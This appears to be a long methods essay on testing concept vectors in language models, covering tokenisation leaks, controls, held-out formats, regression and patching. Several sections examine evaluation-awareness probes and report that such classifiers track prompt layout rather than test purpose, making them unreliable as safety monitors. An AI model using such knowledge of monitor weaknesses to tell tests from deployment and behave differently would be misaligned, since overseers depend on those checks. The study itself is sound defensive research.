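Suppose we want a direction that separates minerals from animals, and the tokeniser splits 80% of the mineral names but only 20% of the animal names. Let **s** be whatever a split name adds to the hidden state on average, compared with a whole one. The mean for minerals then contains 0.8**s** and the mean for animals contains 0.2**s**, so their difference contains 0.6**s**. Over *F* formats, the average difference contains

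$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\big(p_{\text{mineral}}(f) - p_{\text{animal}}(f)\big)\,\mathbf{s},$$

where *p* is the share of names that split in format *f*. If the shares are 80% and 20% in all four of our formats, the average still contains 0.6**s**. If the gap arises in only one of them, and both groups split equally often in the other three, the average contains 0.15**s**.

Suppose **s** is perpendicular to the true difference between minerals and animals and has the same length. With a leak of 0.6**s**, the contrast has a cosine of 0.86 with the true difference. With a leak of 0.15**s**, the cosine is 0.99. If **s** is twice as long, the cosines are 0.64 and 0.96.

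Centring does not reduce the leak. With equal numbers of minerals and animals, the mean over all concepts contains 0.5**s**. Subtracting it leaves 0.3**s** in the minerals and −0.3**s** in the animals, so the difference is still 0.6**s**. Averaging over forty formats with the same gap would also leave a difference of 0.6**s**. In the additive model from earlier, this leak is in the concept part, **c**(*i*), because it stays with the concept in every format.

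More formats help only if they change which words the tokeniser splits. Capital letters, for example, might raise the shares of split names to 95% and 70%, because many animal names that are whole in lower case would then split too. The gap in such a format is only 0.25, and averaging two formats of each kind would leave 0.425**s**. A format that splits nearly every name is therefore useful here, although it gives the model more words to reassemble. A second language may also help, since a word that is whole in English may be split in French, but this has to be checked with the tokeniser.

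The effect of splitting a name into tokens varies with the number of pieces and where the split falls, so this arithmetic simplifies by using a single direction for it. In a large group of names, the part of the effect that varies from name to name will partly average out. A single concept such as "northeastern" has no group to average over, so its vector keeps the whole effect.

### The token at the read-out position

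The last token of "Tell me about hawaii" is "i", while the last token of "Tell me about bread" is the whole word if the tokeniser keeps "bread" intact. A researcher who compares the hidden states at these two tokens is comparing a word ending with a whole word, and will find some difference even if the model represents both concepts equally well. Ending the template with a full stop makes the last token the same for every concept.

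Reading the hidden state at a fixed position, such as the fourth word's place in the template, causes a worse error. For "hawaii" it would return the state at "ha", which doesn't depend on the rest of the word and so can't identify it. Counting backwards from the end of the prompt avoids this if the text after the concept always has the same tokens.

A four-token name also puts everything after it three positions further from the start of the prompt than a one-token name does. Hidden states depend partly on position, so those at the final full stop differ slightly for this reason alone. The effect is probably small at the end of a long prompt, but it varies with the length of the name in every format.

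The hidden state at a prompt's last token can encode the expected form of the answer. For example, Opiełka and colleagues found an opening bracket in vectors from multiple-choice prompts. This is easier to deal with, because if every concept gets the same kind of question, most of the effect is a format offset that centring removes. It becomes a problem when the form of the answer varies with the concept, for instance if the right letter is usually A for minerals and B for animals.

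### Very large values at the first token

Some hidden states contain a few extremely large values, called massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer. They occur mainly at the first token of the text, which in many models is a special start marker. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the affected token can reach hundreds or thousands of times the level of the others.

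According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), almost any token produces the large values if it comes first, in nearly all the models examined. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers transform it the same way whatever follows. This moves its hidden state towards a direction that a later feed-forward network (MLP) greatly amplifies. Delimiters, such as punctuation marks, can behave similarly when they attend mostly to themselves. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace what triggers the amplification to a single number in that network's input, which is always in the same place for a given model.

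These values contain no information about the concept, because the first token comes before it. They contaminate a concept vector averaged over all tokens, but not one read from a single later position. Suppose the first token's hidden state has length 100 and each of the others has length 1. In a prompt of ten tokens, the first contributes a vector of length 10 to the mean, and the other nine together contribute at most 0.9. If the two contributions are at right angles, any two such means have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, even if the later tokens' contributions to them point in opposite directions.

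Centring removes the first token's large contribution to the mean when all the prompts have the same number of tokens. Replacing a one-token name with a four-token name lengthens the prompt from 10 to 13 tokens and reduces that contribution from 10 to 7.7. Subtracting one mean from the other then leaves a vector of length 2.3 in the direction of the large values. The ordinary tokens can add at most 1.8, and usually far less because most of them are the same in both prompts, so the resulting "concept vector" mainly reflects how many tokens the name has.

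The table shows which of these leaks centring removes.

| Leak | Same for every concept in a format? | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop or chat marker at the read-out position | Yes | Gone |
| Expected form of the answer | Yes, if all concepts get the same kind of question | Mostly gone |
| Start token in a mean, prompts of equal length | Yes | Gone |
| Start token in a mean, prompts of unequal length | No | Remains and may dominate |
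| Space, quotation mark or capital that splits some names | No | Remains |
| Word ending at the read-out position | No | Remains |
| Number of tokens in the name | No | Remains |

### Different code for the same description

Methods sections often omit the details that control these leaks. When Noël tried to reproduce published scores for evaluation awareness, the descriptions did not specify whether to drop start tokens and space-only tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, which line endings the prompt file should use, or which layers to search for the best score. After Noël matched the conventions for tokens, line endings and prompt length, the scores for three of the four models were within 0.002 of the published ones.

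Noël's 12 versions of the procedure differ in choices of this kind, and they account for 27.5% of the variance in the scores. The reliability of the differences between models was 0.526 with the version fixed, but only 0.041 when Noël treated the version as one more thing that could have been different. The 27.5% includes the effect of searching different layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation. Noël also wrote all 12 versions rather than collecting them from other researchers.

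A change in line endings reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results. Windows marks the end of a line with two characters, where most other systems use one. Noël's prompts picked up the extra characters when they passed through a spreadsheet-style file, which changed the tokens.

The layout of the prompt also affected which models passed a control. Manek's released code has two layouts, one using the system message and the other using the user's message. For each layout, Noël compared the published scores of four Qwen 2.5 models with the scores of content-free directions, and counted a model as passing if it scored at least two standard deviations above the average for those directions. One model passed with the system layout and two others passed with the user layout. The smallest model's published score is 0.211. The control average is 0.148 with one layout and 0.206 with the other,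 so the model is either 2.07 or 0.18 standard deviations above it. Because 2.07 is barely above the threshold, I would give less weight to which models passed than to the difference between 2.07 and 0.18.

Models in the same family can also differ. Noël found that the software for OLMo-2 puts a start token before the prompt in the smaller models but not in the 32-billion-parameter one. Removing the start token by name therefore removes the first position in the smaller models but nothing in the largest, where the first word of the prompt comes first and probably has the very large values.

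### A token audit

A token audit can reveal most of these leaks before anyone runs the model. The audit is a table with one row per prompt that records the concept's tokens, their number, the token at the read-out position and the length of the whole prompt. We have to tokenise each complete prompt exactly as the model receives it, because tokenising the template and the concept separately and joining the results can produce different tokens from the ones the model receives.

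With the table in hand, we can check and repair the design in five steps.

1. Make sure that the read-out token is the same for every concept in a format. If it isn't, add a fixed piece of text after the concept and read there.
2. Compare the number of tokens, and the share of split names, between the groups of concepts in each format.
3. If they differ, match the groups on these counts or compare like with like.
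4. Leave the first position out of every mean, whatever token it contains, and treat all other special tokens the same way in every format and model. Then look at the lengths of the remaining hidden states, since a delimiter may also have very large values.
5. Build the same contrast from the input embeddings of the concept's tokens, and compare it with the one from the chosen layer.

A fixed ending, such as the closing sentence of the carrier prompt, gives the model extra tokens in which to reassemble the name before the read-out. It also keeps the distance between the end of the name and the read-out position constant, though the distance from the start of the prompt can still vary. It doesn't help if the model fails to reassemble the name. The ending should begin with text that the tokeniser won't merge with the name, and the audit will show whether the two merge.

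Matching the groups by leaving names out can discard most of the data. Suppose the tokeniser splits 40 of 50 minerals and 10 of 50 animals. We could then keep only 10 split and 10 whole names in each group, or 40 of the 100. It is better to compute the contrast separately for split and whole names and average the results. The leak **s** cancels in both contrasts. If *v* is the variance between names within a group, the averaged contrast has a variance of 0.0625*v*, compared with 0.1*v* for the smaller matched groups. Both are less precise than the original, unbalanced contrast, which has a variance of 0.04*v* but includes the leak.

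Neither method makes the groups alike in other respects. Tokenisers split rare words more often, so a split animal name tends to refer to an unusual animal, and minerals may be rarer than animals even among names that stay whole. It would help to record how common each word is and, when the lists are long enough, to match on that too.

Comparing with the input embeddings shows how much of a result is available from the tokens alone. The embeddings have to be taken at the concept's own tokens, because the tokens of a fixed prompt ending have the same embeddings for every concept and the contrast would be zero. A strong result in the embeddings isn't necessarily a leak, since the embedding of "bread" also reflects what the word means. But if the contrast separates minerals from animals no better at layer 20 than in the embeddings, it gives no evidence that the later layers add anything.

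Cowley and colleagues measured whether the differences between words for states of water follow the same pattern as the differences between temperatures in degrees Celsius. The agreement was strongest at layer 5 of their Gemma model, where the correlation was 0.65, compared with an average of 0.35 when they shuffled the pairs. At layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text, the correlation was already 0.56, compared with 0.34 for shuffled pairs. Nearly three quarters of the layer 5 agreement beyond chance was therefore present at layer 0. These vectors are means over whole texts, so at layer 0 they mostly reflect which words the texts contain, and nearby temperatures often share a digit. The pattern may still be real, but much of it could come from the choice of words and numerals.

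## How to test whether the direction follows the concept or the format

A token audit can find faults in the prompts, but only tests of the finished direction can show what it responds to. The easiest test needs only the text of the prompts, while the strongest needs prompts written to separate the concept from the format.

### Predicting the label from the text

If a direction separates prompts that contain a concept from prompts that don't, we can train a simple classifier on the text of the same prompts and see whether it separates them too. If it does, the direction may reflect wording or layout, and the separation is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept.

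Noël ran this check on the 400 prompts used to score directions for evaluation awareness. A classifier given only the frequencies of 725 words distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so almost any layout-sensitive direction will score well on them.

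This doesn't prove that the directions ignore evaluation. Noël notes that the comparison isn't fair, because the text classifier was trained on the labels of these prompts, while the directions came from other prompts. The problem is in the scoring set, and using a different set would fix it. The same problem affects a second concept, refusal, which is tested by separating harmful instructions from harmless ones. Word counts again gave 0.993, and length alone gave 0.799.

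*Structured but Silent* (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's query calls for, then tested them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. These classifiers got 79% right. A classifier based on short word sequences and another based on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that reflect a sentence's meaning, each got about 62%. The hidden states therefore held information that these two text classifiers missed, though a better text classifier might have found some of it.

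For a concept such as bread, the prompts contain the word "bread", so a classifier using word counts can identify the concept from that word alone. We should therefore delete the concept's name from every prompt and test whether the classifier can predict the concept from the remaining text. In a crossed design, where all concepts share the same templates, the remaining text is identical for every concept and the classifier can only guess. If the texts were written separately for each concept, the classifier may succeed, and then topic or style could account for part of the vector. All versions of a prompt should stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the classifier can succeed by recognising near-copies.

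### Comparing cosines within and across formats

A second test also needs little computation, because it reuses the vectors for each concept in each format that we computed to build the average. If the vectors follow the concept, those for the same concept in two formats should be more similar than those for two concepts in the same format. The function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues studied fail this test badly, since they group by question type (the format) rather than by relation (the concept).

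In the preprint *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. They built directions for concepts such as a knife, with a separate direction for each sentence template, such as "pick up the knife and ..." or "move the knife to ...". They report that directions for the same concept from different templates were substantially more similar than directions for different concepts from the same template, as expected if the directions follow the concept. When they used the directions to suppress dangerous actions, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 8.1% with one family of templates and 8.7% with another.

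I think this test was easy to pass. Every template instructs a robot and names the object, so the directions could be similar because they encode the word "knife" or the preparation to handle one. Each direction is also a first principal component, the axis along which a concept's hidden states vary most, rather than an average, so its stability may not carry over to a format-averaged vector.

The additive model shows what the comparison measures. Let *M*, *C*, *F* and *G* be the average squared lengths of the overall mean, the concept part, the format offset and the interaction. If these parts are at right angles, there are many concepts and the noise is negligible, the cosines before centring are roughly

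$$\text{same concept, different formats: } \frac{M+C}{M+C+F+G}, \qquad \text{different concepts, same format: } \frac{M+F}{M+C+F+G}.$$

The first is higher whenever *C* exceeds *F*, so a vector can fail because of a large format offset that centring would have removed.

After centring within each format, the cosine for the same concept in two formats becomes *C*/(*C* + *G*), the quantity we want. But centring makes the cosine between different concepts in one format uninformative, because centred vectors add up to zero. With 20 concept vectors of similar length, that cosine averages about −0.05 whatever the vectors represent. A better benchmark is the cosine between two vectors for the same concept in the same format, each built from half of the prompts, which shows how much of the disagreement between formats is noise. In Noël's data this benchmark was almost exactly 1, so noise explains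 almost none of the disagreement between framings.

Low similarity between the vectors for different concepts is weak evidence that they follow the concepts, even without centring. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies concept vectors in image models, notes that most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. High similarity is more informative, because it suggests that the vectors share something other than their concepts. With two of the methods in that study, more training data made the vectors for different concepts more alike and less robust to changes such as a new background. Their classification accuracy stayed stable, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

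### Scoring directions without the concept

A direction unrelated to the concept may also reach an AUROC of 0.6, even though chance is 0.5. We can check by building content-free directions and testing them on the same task.

They can score well because two sets of prompts usually differ in many ways at once. Let **δ** be the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets, **Σ** the covariance within each set, and *D* the number of coordinates. Along a random direction, the average squared distance between the means is |**δ**|²/*D*, and the average variance is tr(**Σ**)/*D*. The number of coordinates cancels, so the separation *s*, measured in standard deviations, is given by

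$$s^2 \approx \frac{|\boldsymbol{\delta}|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma})}, \qquad \text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the evaluation-awareness prompts, Noël calculates an average of 0.570 at a single layer and observes 0.599. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicts differences between models that the observed scores don't show. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers then raises the score further.

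The scrambling has to match the way the real direction was built. For the question set by Nguyen and colleagues, let **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ be the hidden states for the two answers to question *i*. Noël kept the pairs but reversed each difference at random:

$$\mathbf{d}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(\mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{b}_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

The questions, token positions, layers and scoring rule all stay the same. Only the link between an answer and its label disappears.

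Across four Qwen 2.5 models and two prompt layouts, the content-free directions had average scores between 70% and 116% of Manek's published values. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free averages were 0.220 and 0.203. Noël then tested 11 combinations of model and concept, covering evaluation awareness and refusal. Only 3 of the real directions scored at least two standard deviations above their content-free average.

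That count depends heavily on the threshold. The median direction was 1.8 standard deviations above its control, so about twice as many would have passed with a slightly lower threshold. The result is a good reason to distrust an individual score without its control, but it doesn't show that eight of the directions carry no information about their concepts.

Random vectors are a simpler but less reliable control. With random vectors, 6 of 7 models fell below the control average, compared with 3 of 7 with scrambled labels. The difference comes from choosing the best layer. A real direction changes gradually from layer to layer, so its scores at neighbouring layers are similar. If the random vectors change faster, choosing the best layer gives them more independent chances at a high score. Noël matched the random vectors to the real direction in similarity between adjacent layers but not between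 distant ones, and therefore treats scrambled labels as the main control.

Some findings hold after correcting for the choice of the best layer. Noël estimated how much this choice raised Chaudhary and colleagues' scores and subtracted that amount. The correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. This correction is weaker than a control with scrambled labels, which would have required rerunning 15 models.

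Wen and colleagues used both kinds of control in a retrieval test. For each of seven concepts, they took the ten new robot episodes in which its direction was most active, and two of the researchers judged whether each episode matched the concept. On average, 88% matched, compared with 26% for random directions and 31% when they shuffled the concept names among the directions. The margin is wide, but blinded judges would make the test stronger.

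To test a format-averaged vector, we can scramble the concept names separately within each format and then average as usual. The resulting vectors keep the formats and the noise but mix up the concepts. They are shorter than the real ones because unrelated vectors partly cancel when averaged, so any test that depends on length should first scale them to match. It's best to use at least a few hundred scrambles, because with only 20 the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

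A direction that beats this control depends on the labels, but it may represent the prompt format instead of the concept. If all the bread prompts are questions and all the dust prompts are statements, scrambling the labels breaks their link with sentence type as well as with the concept. The real direction will then easily beat the control even if it represents only the difference between questions and statements.

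### Leaving a format out

Holding out one format at a time, as when choosing the layer, also tests whether a finished vector works on formats that weren't used to build it.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) ran such a test on directions that separate true from false statements. It trained classifiers on hidden states from statements alone, then tested them on prompts that added an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. With the instruction added, classifiers for arithmetic lost less performance than those for facts. Performance dropped sharply at particular layers on two of the factual tasks, and a large gap persisted on three others.

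The same study found that directions trained with and without the instruction mostly had low cosine similarity, even for arithmetic, where performance dropped less. The two tests can disagree because many different directions may separate the same two sets of statements. A low cosine therefore shows that the directions aren't interchangeable as vectors, but one of them may still separate the statements in the held-out test.

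A full table of results across training and test conditions is more informative than a test on a single held-out format. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of five concepts a fine-tuned model was hiding. It used 16 conditions, which combined four prompting set-ups with different fine-tuning settings, and tested the classifier from each condition on the other fifteen. It reports that the concept information transferred across many of the conditions, with chance at 20%. A weak row or column in such a table shows which change of condition lowers accuracy, whereas an average over all the cells could hide it.

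To test the 20 concepts from the earlier plan, we centre their vectors from the held-out format, compare each with the 20 format-averaged vectors, and count how often the closest one belongs to the same concept. Random guessing would give one correct match on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. Four correct matches would be evidence that something carries over to the held-out format, but the count should be much closer to 20 if the vectors are to be used in new formats.

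Centring the held-out vectors makes the task easier because it removes the new format's offset. A monitor that reads one live prompt at a time may not have the mean needed for centring. The offset shifts all the scores in a format by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking but can push every prompt over a fixed threshold. We should report both the AUROC within the new format and the accuracy with the old threshold. A good AUROC with poor accuracy means the direction still works but the threshold needs resetting.

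The test is harder when the held-out format differs more from the formats used to build the vector. A vector built from three requests to explain bread will probably pass on a fourth such request, even if it follows the format rather than the concept.

### Crossing format with label

The most demanding test uses prompts whose concept and format predict opposite labels. The clearest example is Devbunova's March 2026 preprint, which uses four groups of prompts. The table shows the percentage of each group that two classifiers labelled as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

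| Prompts | Source | Classifier trained on benchmark questions and user requests | Classifier trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | The benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompts | The dialogue benchmark MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | ShareGPT, a collection of chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | ShareGPT, rewritten by the model DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

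Layout affected the first classifier far more than purpose did. Changing the purpose while keeping the benchmark layout raised its figure by only 4.3 percentage points. Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the benchmark questions and ordinary requests on length before training. The figure for rewritten requests stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at the other layers reported.

Small details of layout affected the classifier's labels. Some rewritten requests contained an answer field that the rewriting model had added or filled in. Before Devbunova removed these, the classifier labelled only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as evaluation.

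These percentages show that the classifier fails as a detector of tests, but they depend on a threshold, so they don't rule out that the first direction contains some information about purpose. A large format offset could lift both groups of benchmark-style prompts over the threshold even if real benchmark questions scored consistently higher than rewritten requests. The AUROC between those two groups would show whether the direction separates them.

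Training on all four groups seems to fix the classifier, although Devbunova tested it only on prompts from the training sources. As the table shows, all the prompts labelled deployment came from ShareGPT, and none of those labelled evaluation did. The classifier could therefore have learned the topics ShareGPT users tend to ask about, which stay the same when a prompt is rewritten.

In an appendix to the preprint, Devbunova comes closer to testing on new sources by running both classifiers on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Both classifiers labelled every prompt as deployment. Devbunova concludes that such classifiers shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. I think the result is also evidence against the repair, because a classifier that had learned to recognise tests should have flagged some of these benchmark prompts. The evidence isn't conclusive,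 since a bare harmful request may contain nothing that marks it as a test. However, Devbunova notes that Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers consistently flagged safety benchmarks.

A stronger fix would use several sources for each label and hold out whole sources for testing. For example, we could hold out GSM8K and one chat collection, train on the rest, then test on those two. The same model should also rewrite prompts in every group, including turning benchmark questions into casual chat, so that its writing style doesn't correlate with the label.

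Concepts such as bread are easier to separate from format than evaluation awareness is, because a researcher can put them into any format. A prompt often counts as a test because of its source. One way to address this is to put different framings around the same task texts, as Noël does.

### Why removing format by regression may settle nothing

Without a crossed data set, we can try to remove the effect of format by calculation. We predict each hidden state from features of the format, subtract the prediction, and test whether the label can still be recovered from the remainder.

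In the June 2026 preprint *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier detects the type of reasoning or the task format. They gave Qwen3 14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear classifier on the hidden states at the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32. They then removed the part of the hidden states that they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

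In one paper's test, all the deductive problems came from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC and all the abductive ones from αNLI. Removing information about the source dataset therefore also removed information about the type of reasoning. Accuracy at predicting the type had to fall to about chance whether the hidden states reflected reasoning, format or both, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that format explains the entire separation between the types.

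A simpler case with two labels shows why. Let the label *L* and a format feature *X* each be +1 or −1 equally often, with a correlation of φ, and suppose that the hidden state is

$$\mathbf{h} = L\,\mathbf{c} + X\,\mathbf{f} + \text{noise}.$$

Predicting **h** from *X* alone gives *X*(**f** + φ**c**), because the format feature gets credit for the part of the concept that goes along with it. After we subtract this, the mean of the prompts with *L* = +1 is

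$$\mathbf{c} + \varphi\,\mathbf{f} - \varphi(\mathbf{f} + \varphi\,\mathbf{c}) = (1-\varphi^2)\,\mathbf{c}.$$

The format's effect is gone, as intended, but the concept's effect has shrunk too. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other have the feature, φ is 0.6 and 64% of the concept's effect remains. If the shares are 95% and 5%, φ is 0.9 and only 19% remains. If the feature determines the label, φ is 1 and none of the effect remains. This was the case in the reasoning study, where the source determined the type of reasoning.

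Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may remove a genuine signal. They suggest a milder version that removes only the number of options and the response length, but leave it for later work. That version would have problems too. The abduction problems come from αNLI, the only dataset with two options per problem, so the number of options identifies abduction perfectly. Response length depends on what the model writes, so if deduction takes more steps to write out, removing length removes part of the reasoning.

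The paper's other figures don't separate the explanations either. When the researchers kept only the two benchmarks with four options, LogiQA and ARC, the classifier was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy. But these benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and subject, and the classifier may have relied on those differences. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly got 33.3%. This looks like an error, because recognising every αNLI problem and guessing between the other two types should give about 67%.

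The study also compared steering along the direction between two types of reasoning with steering equally strongly along random directions. The test used at most 15 problems that the model had previously answered wrongly. The real direction corrected 40.0% of them and random directions corrected 31.7% on average, a difference of little more than one problem. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. This result doesn't support a special role for the direction, but a test with so few problems could easily have missed a real effect.

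The study establishes that perfect accuracy on three benchmarks is no evidence of three kinds of reasoning, because a classifier that recognised the benchmarks would do equally well. To distinguish the kind of reasoning from the benchmark, researchers would need deductive, inductive and abductive problems with the same layout, number of options and vocabulary, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

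Regression can still help when the format varies within each label. We should first try to predict the label from the format features alone. If the prediction is perfect, regression can't separate the concept from the format, and we need new prompts. If it is only partly accurate, we can use regression to remove the format features, then check whether the fraction of the concept's effect that remains matches the fraction that should remain.

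### A verdict on an invented vector

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher wants a direction for danger, so she subtracts the mean hidden state for 40 harmless activities, such as knitting, from the mean for 40 dangerous ones, such as welding. She does this in four formats that all ask for advice about taking up the activity: an English question, a French question, a forum post and an email to an instructor. She then averages the four differences and tests the resulting direction on 80 other activities, half of them dangerous.

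| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Predict danger from the text without the activity's name | AUROC 0.50 | Pass, guaranteed by the shared templates |
| Predict danger from the number of tokens in the name | AUROC 0.56 | Pass |
| Compare the four formats' directions | Average cosine 0.70, against 0.95 for two halves of the activities in one format | Pass |
| Compare with content-free directions | AUROC 0.91, against an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08 | Pass |
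| Leave out each advice format in turn | Average AUROC 0.89 | Pass |
| Test on a database record that ends with an empty page-number field | AUROC 0.63, with the same control | Fail |

The score of 0.63 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the control. This could mean that the model barely processes danger when it has to fill in a page number. The direction could also represent something that all four advice formats share. In those formats, the model prepares to give a warning when asked how to take up welding but not when asked about knitting.

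The researcher writes a crossed set of prompts to separate danger from the model's readiness to warn. Half the prompts ask for safety warnings about an activity, even when the activity is harmless, and half ask for a page number. The table gives the mean score along the direction she is testing, on an arbitrary scale.

| Activity | Model about to give a warning | Model about to give a page number |
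|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Harmless | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Changing the prompt from a request for a page number to a request for warnings raises the score by 0.75, whether the activity is harmless or dangerous. Changing the activity from harmless to dangerous raises it by only 0.15 with either prompt. A request for warnings about knitting scores far higher than a request for a page number about welding, so the direction mostly follows the model's readiness to warn.

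Part of the 0.75 gap could be an ordinary format offset, since all the prompts in a column ask for the same thing. But an offset alone would have cancelled out when the researcher built the direction, because dangerous and harmless activities appeared in the same formats. The direction could include the model's readiness to warn only because the advice prompts produced that readiness for welding and not for knitting.

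I would not call this a danger vector. It might still help predict when the model will give a warning in a conversation about hobbies, and the gap of 0.15 suggests that it also represents danger itself to a small degree. A better vector would have to be built from formats in which the model warns about either every activity or none. The researcher could replace two of the advice formats with a request for safety warnings and the database record, then repeat the tests. She would also need a new held-out format, because the record would now be part of the average.

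## How to test whether the model uses the averaged vector

The tests in the previous section show that the hidden states contain information about the concept, but a format-averaged vector can pass all of them without affecting the model's output. To find out whether later layers use that information, researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the output changes.

### Information the model ignores

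Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are both +1 for bread and −1 for dust, but the later layers use only the first. The second coordinate separates the concepts perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the model's output. The difference of means is (2, 2), so half of its squared length comes from a coordinate that the model doesn't use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call the set of changes that have no effect the behavioural null-space. If ψ is everything the model computes after a given layer, and *X* is the set of hidden states under study, it is

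$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\mathbf{v} : \psi(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}) = \psi(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{for all } \mathbf{x} \in X\}.$$

The Concept Vectors of Opiełka and colleagues may partly encode information that the model doesn't use. They distinguish word relations well across prompt formats, but activation patching did not identify the attention heads that produce them.

### Why a mean may be a state the model never produces

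The mean of a concept's hidden states lies among them if they fill a solid ball, but it can fall in a gap between them if they form separate clusters. Suppose open-ended prompts about bread give the state (1, 0) and multiple-choice prompts give (0, 1), so the mean is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that a unit in a later layer makes the word "bread" more likely, and becomes active only when both coordinates are above 0.4. The mean activates this unit, but neither kind of prompt does. An experimenter who put the mean into the model would see "bread" become more likely and wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the average.

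Grant and colleagues built small artificial networks in which misleading effects like this occur. They also describe dormant changes, which affect the output only in situations the experimenter didn't test. In real models, they examined three common kinds of intervention, including one that moves hidden states along a difference of means. All three produced sets of states that differed more from the natural ones than two natural sets differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because departures within the null-space don't undermine claims about the output.

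*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) provides some evidence that patching can work with artificial states. It patched an OLMo model with states calculated from a formula for how hidden states differ between prompts, instead of states taken from another run, and got nearly the same results as ordinary patching. This is weaker evidence for averaged vectors, because each calculated state imitates the state for one particular prompt and a mean over formats does not.

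### Patching and steering step by step

Suppose a prompt asks for the Spanish word for dust, and we want to know whether a vector for bread changes the answer to "pan".

1. Run the model on one or more source prompts about bread, and store the hidden state at a chosen position and layer.
2. Start running the model on the target prompt about dust, and stop at the same layer.
3. To patch, replace the target's hidden state with the stored one. To steer, keep the target's hidden state and add a vector to it, **h**′ = **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength.
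4. Let the model finish the run, and record what it writes.

Patching is a stricter test of a vector than steering, because the new state has to supply everything the later layers need from that position. Steering leaves the rest of the target's state in place, so it can succeed with a vector that contains much less. The strength of steering is also adjustable, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output in some way.

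Busigin and Pinter score a patch by the share of the gap it closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{target baseline}}{\text{source baseline} - \text{target baseline}}$$

For example, "pan" might have a probability of 2% in the prompt about dust and 82% in the same prompt about bread. A patch that raises it from 2% to 42% closes half the gap.

### Averaging a concept over five language pairs

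In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched an averaged hidden state into a translation prompt. Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a new word to translate. All the prompts use the same layout, with each word in quotation marks after the name of its language.

They began with single states in Llama 2 7B. The source prompt might translate "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt "lemon" from French to Chinese. They took the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt and patched it into the same position in the target prompt, one layer at a time. When they patched at layers up to 11, the model wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it tended to write "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers "book" in Italian. The model therefore seems to determine the output language before the concept.

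This order is compatible with two hypotheses. The model may represent the concept separately from the language, or it may have only language-specific versions of each concept, such as the German version of "book", and translate directly between them. In the additive model from earlier, with the language pair as the prompt format, there is no interaction between concept and format under the first hypothesis, while under the second the interaction contains everything about the concept.

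The hypotheses lead to opposite predictions about an average over language pairs. If the concept part is the same in every pair, averaging leaves it unchanged and blends only the language parts, so the model should still be able to translate the result. If there are only language-specific versions of the concept, the average mixes five different versions, and the model should do worse with it than with a single version.

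To test this, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced that token's hidden state at one layer and all later layers, because the end of the prompt takes information from the word at several layers. A single German-to-Italian state for "book" made the model write the Chinese word for "book" when the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. Both hypotheses predict this. They then used the mean of five states for "book", with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. The probability of the right Chinese word went up. It also went up in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

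### What the same-language control adds

Averaging five states might help only because it reduces noise from the worked examples. Dumas and colleagues checked this by averaging the states from five German-to-Italian prompts for the same concept, each with different examples. This average did no better than a single state, so the gain seems to require different languages, not just more prompts.

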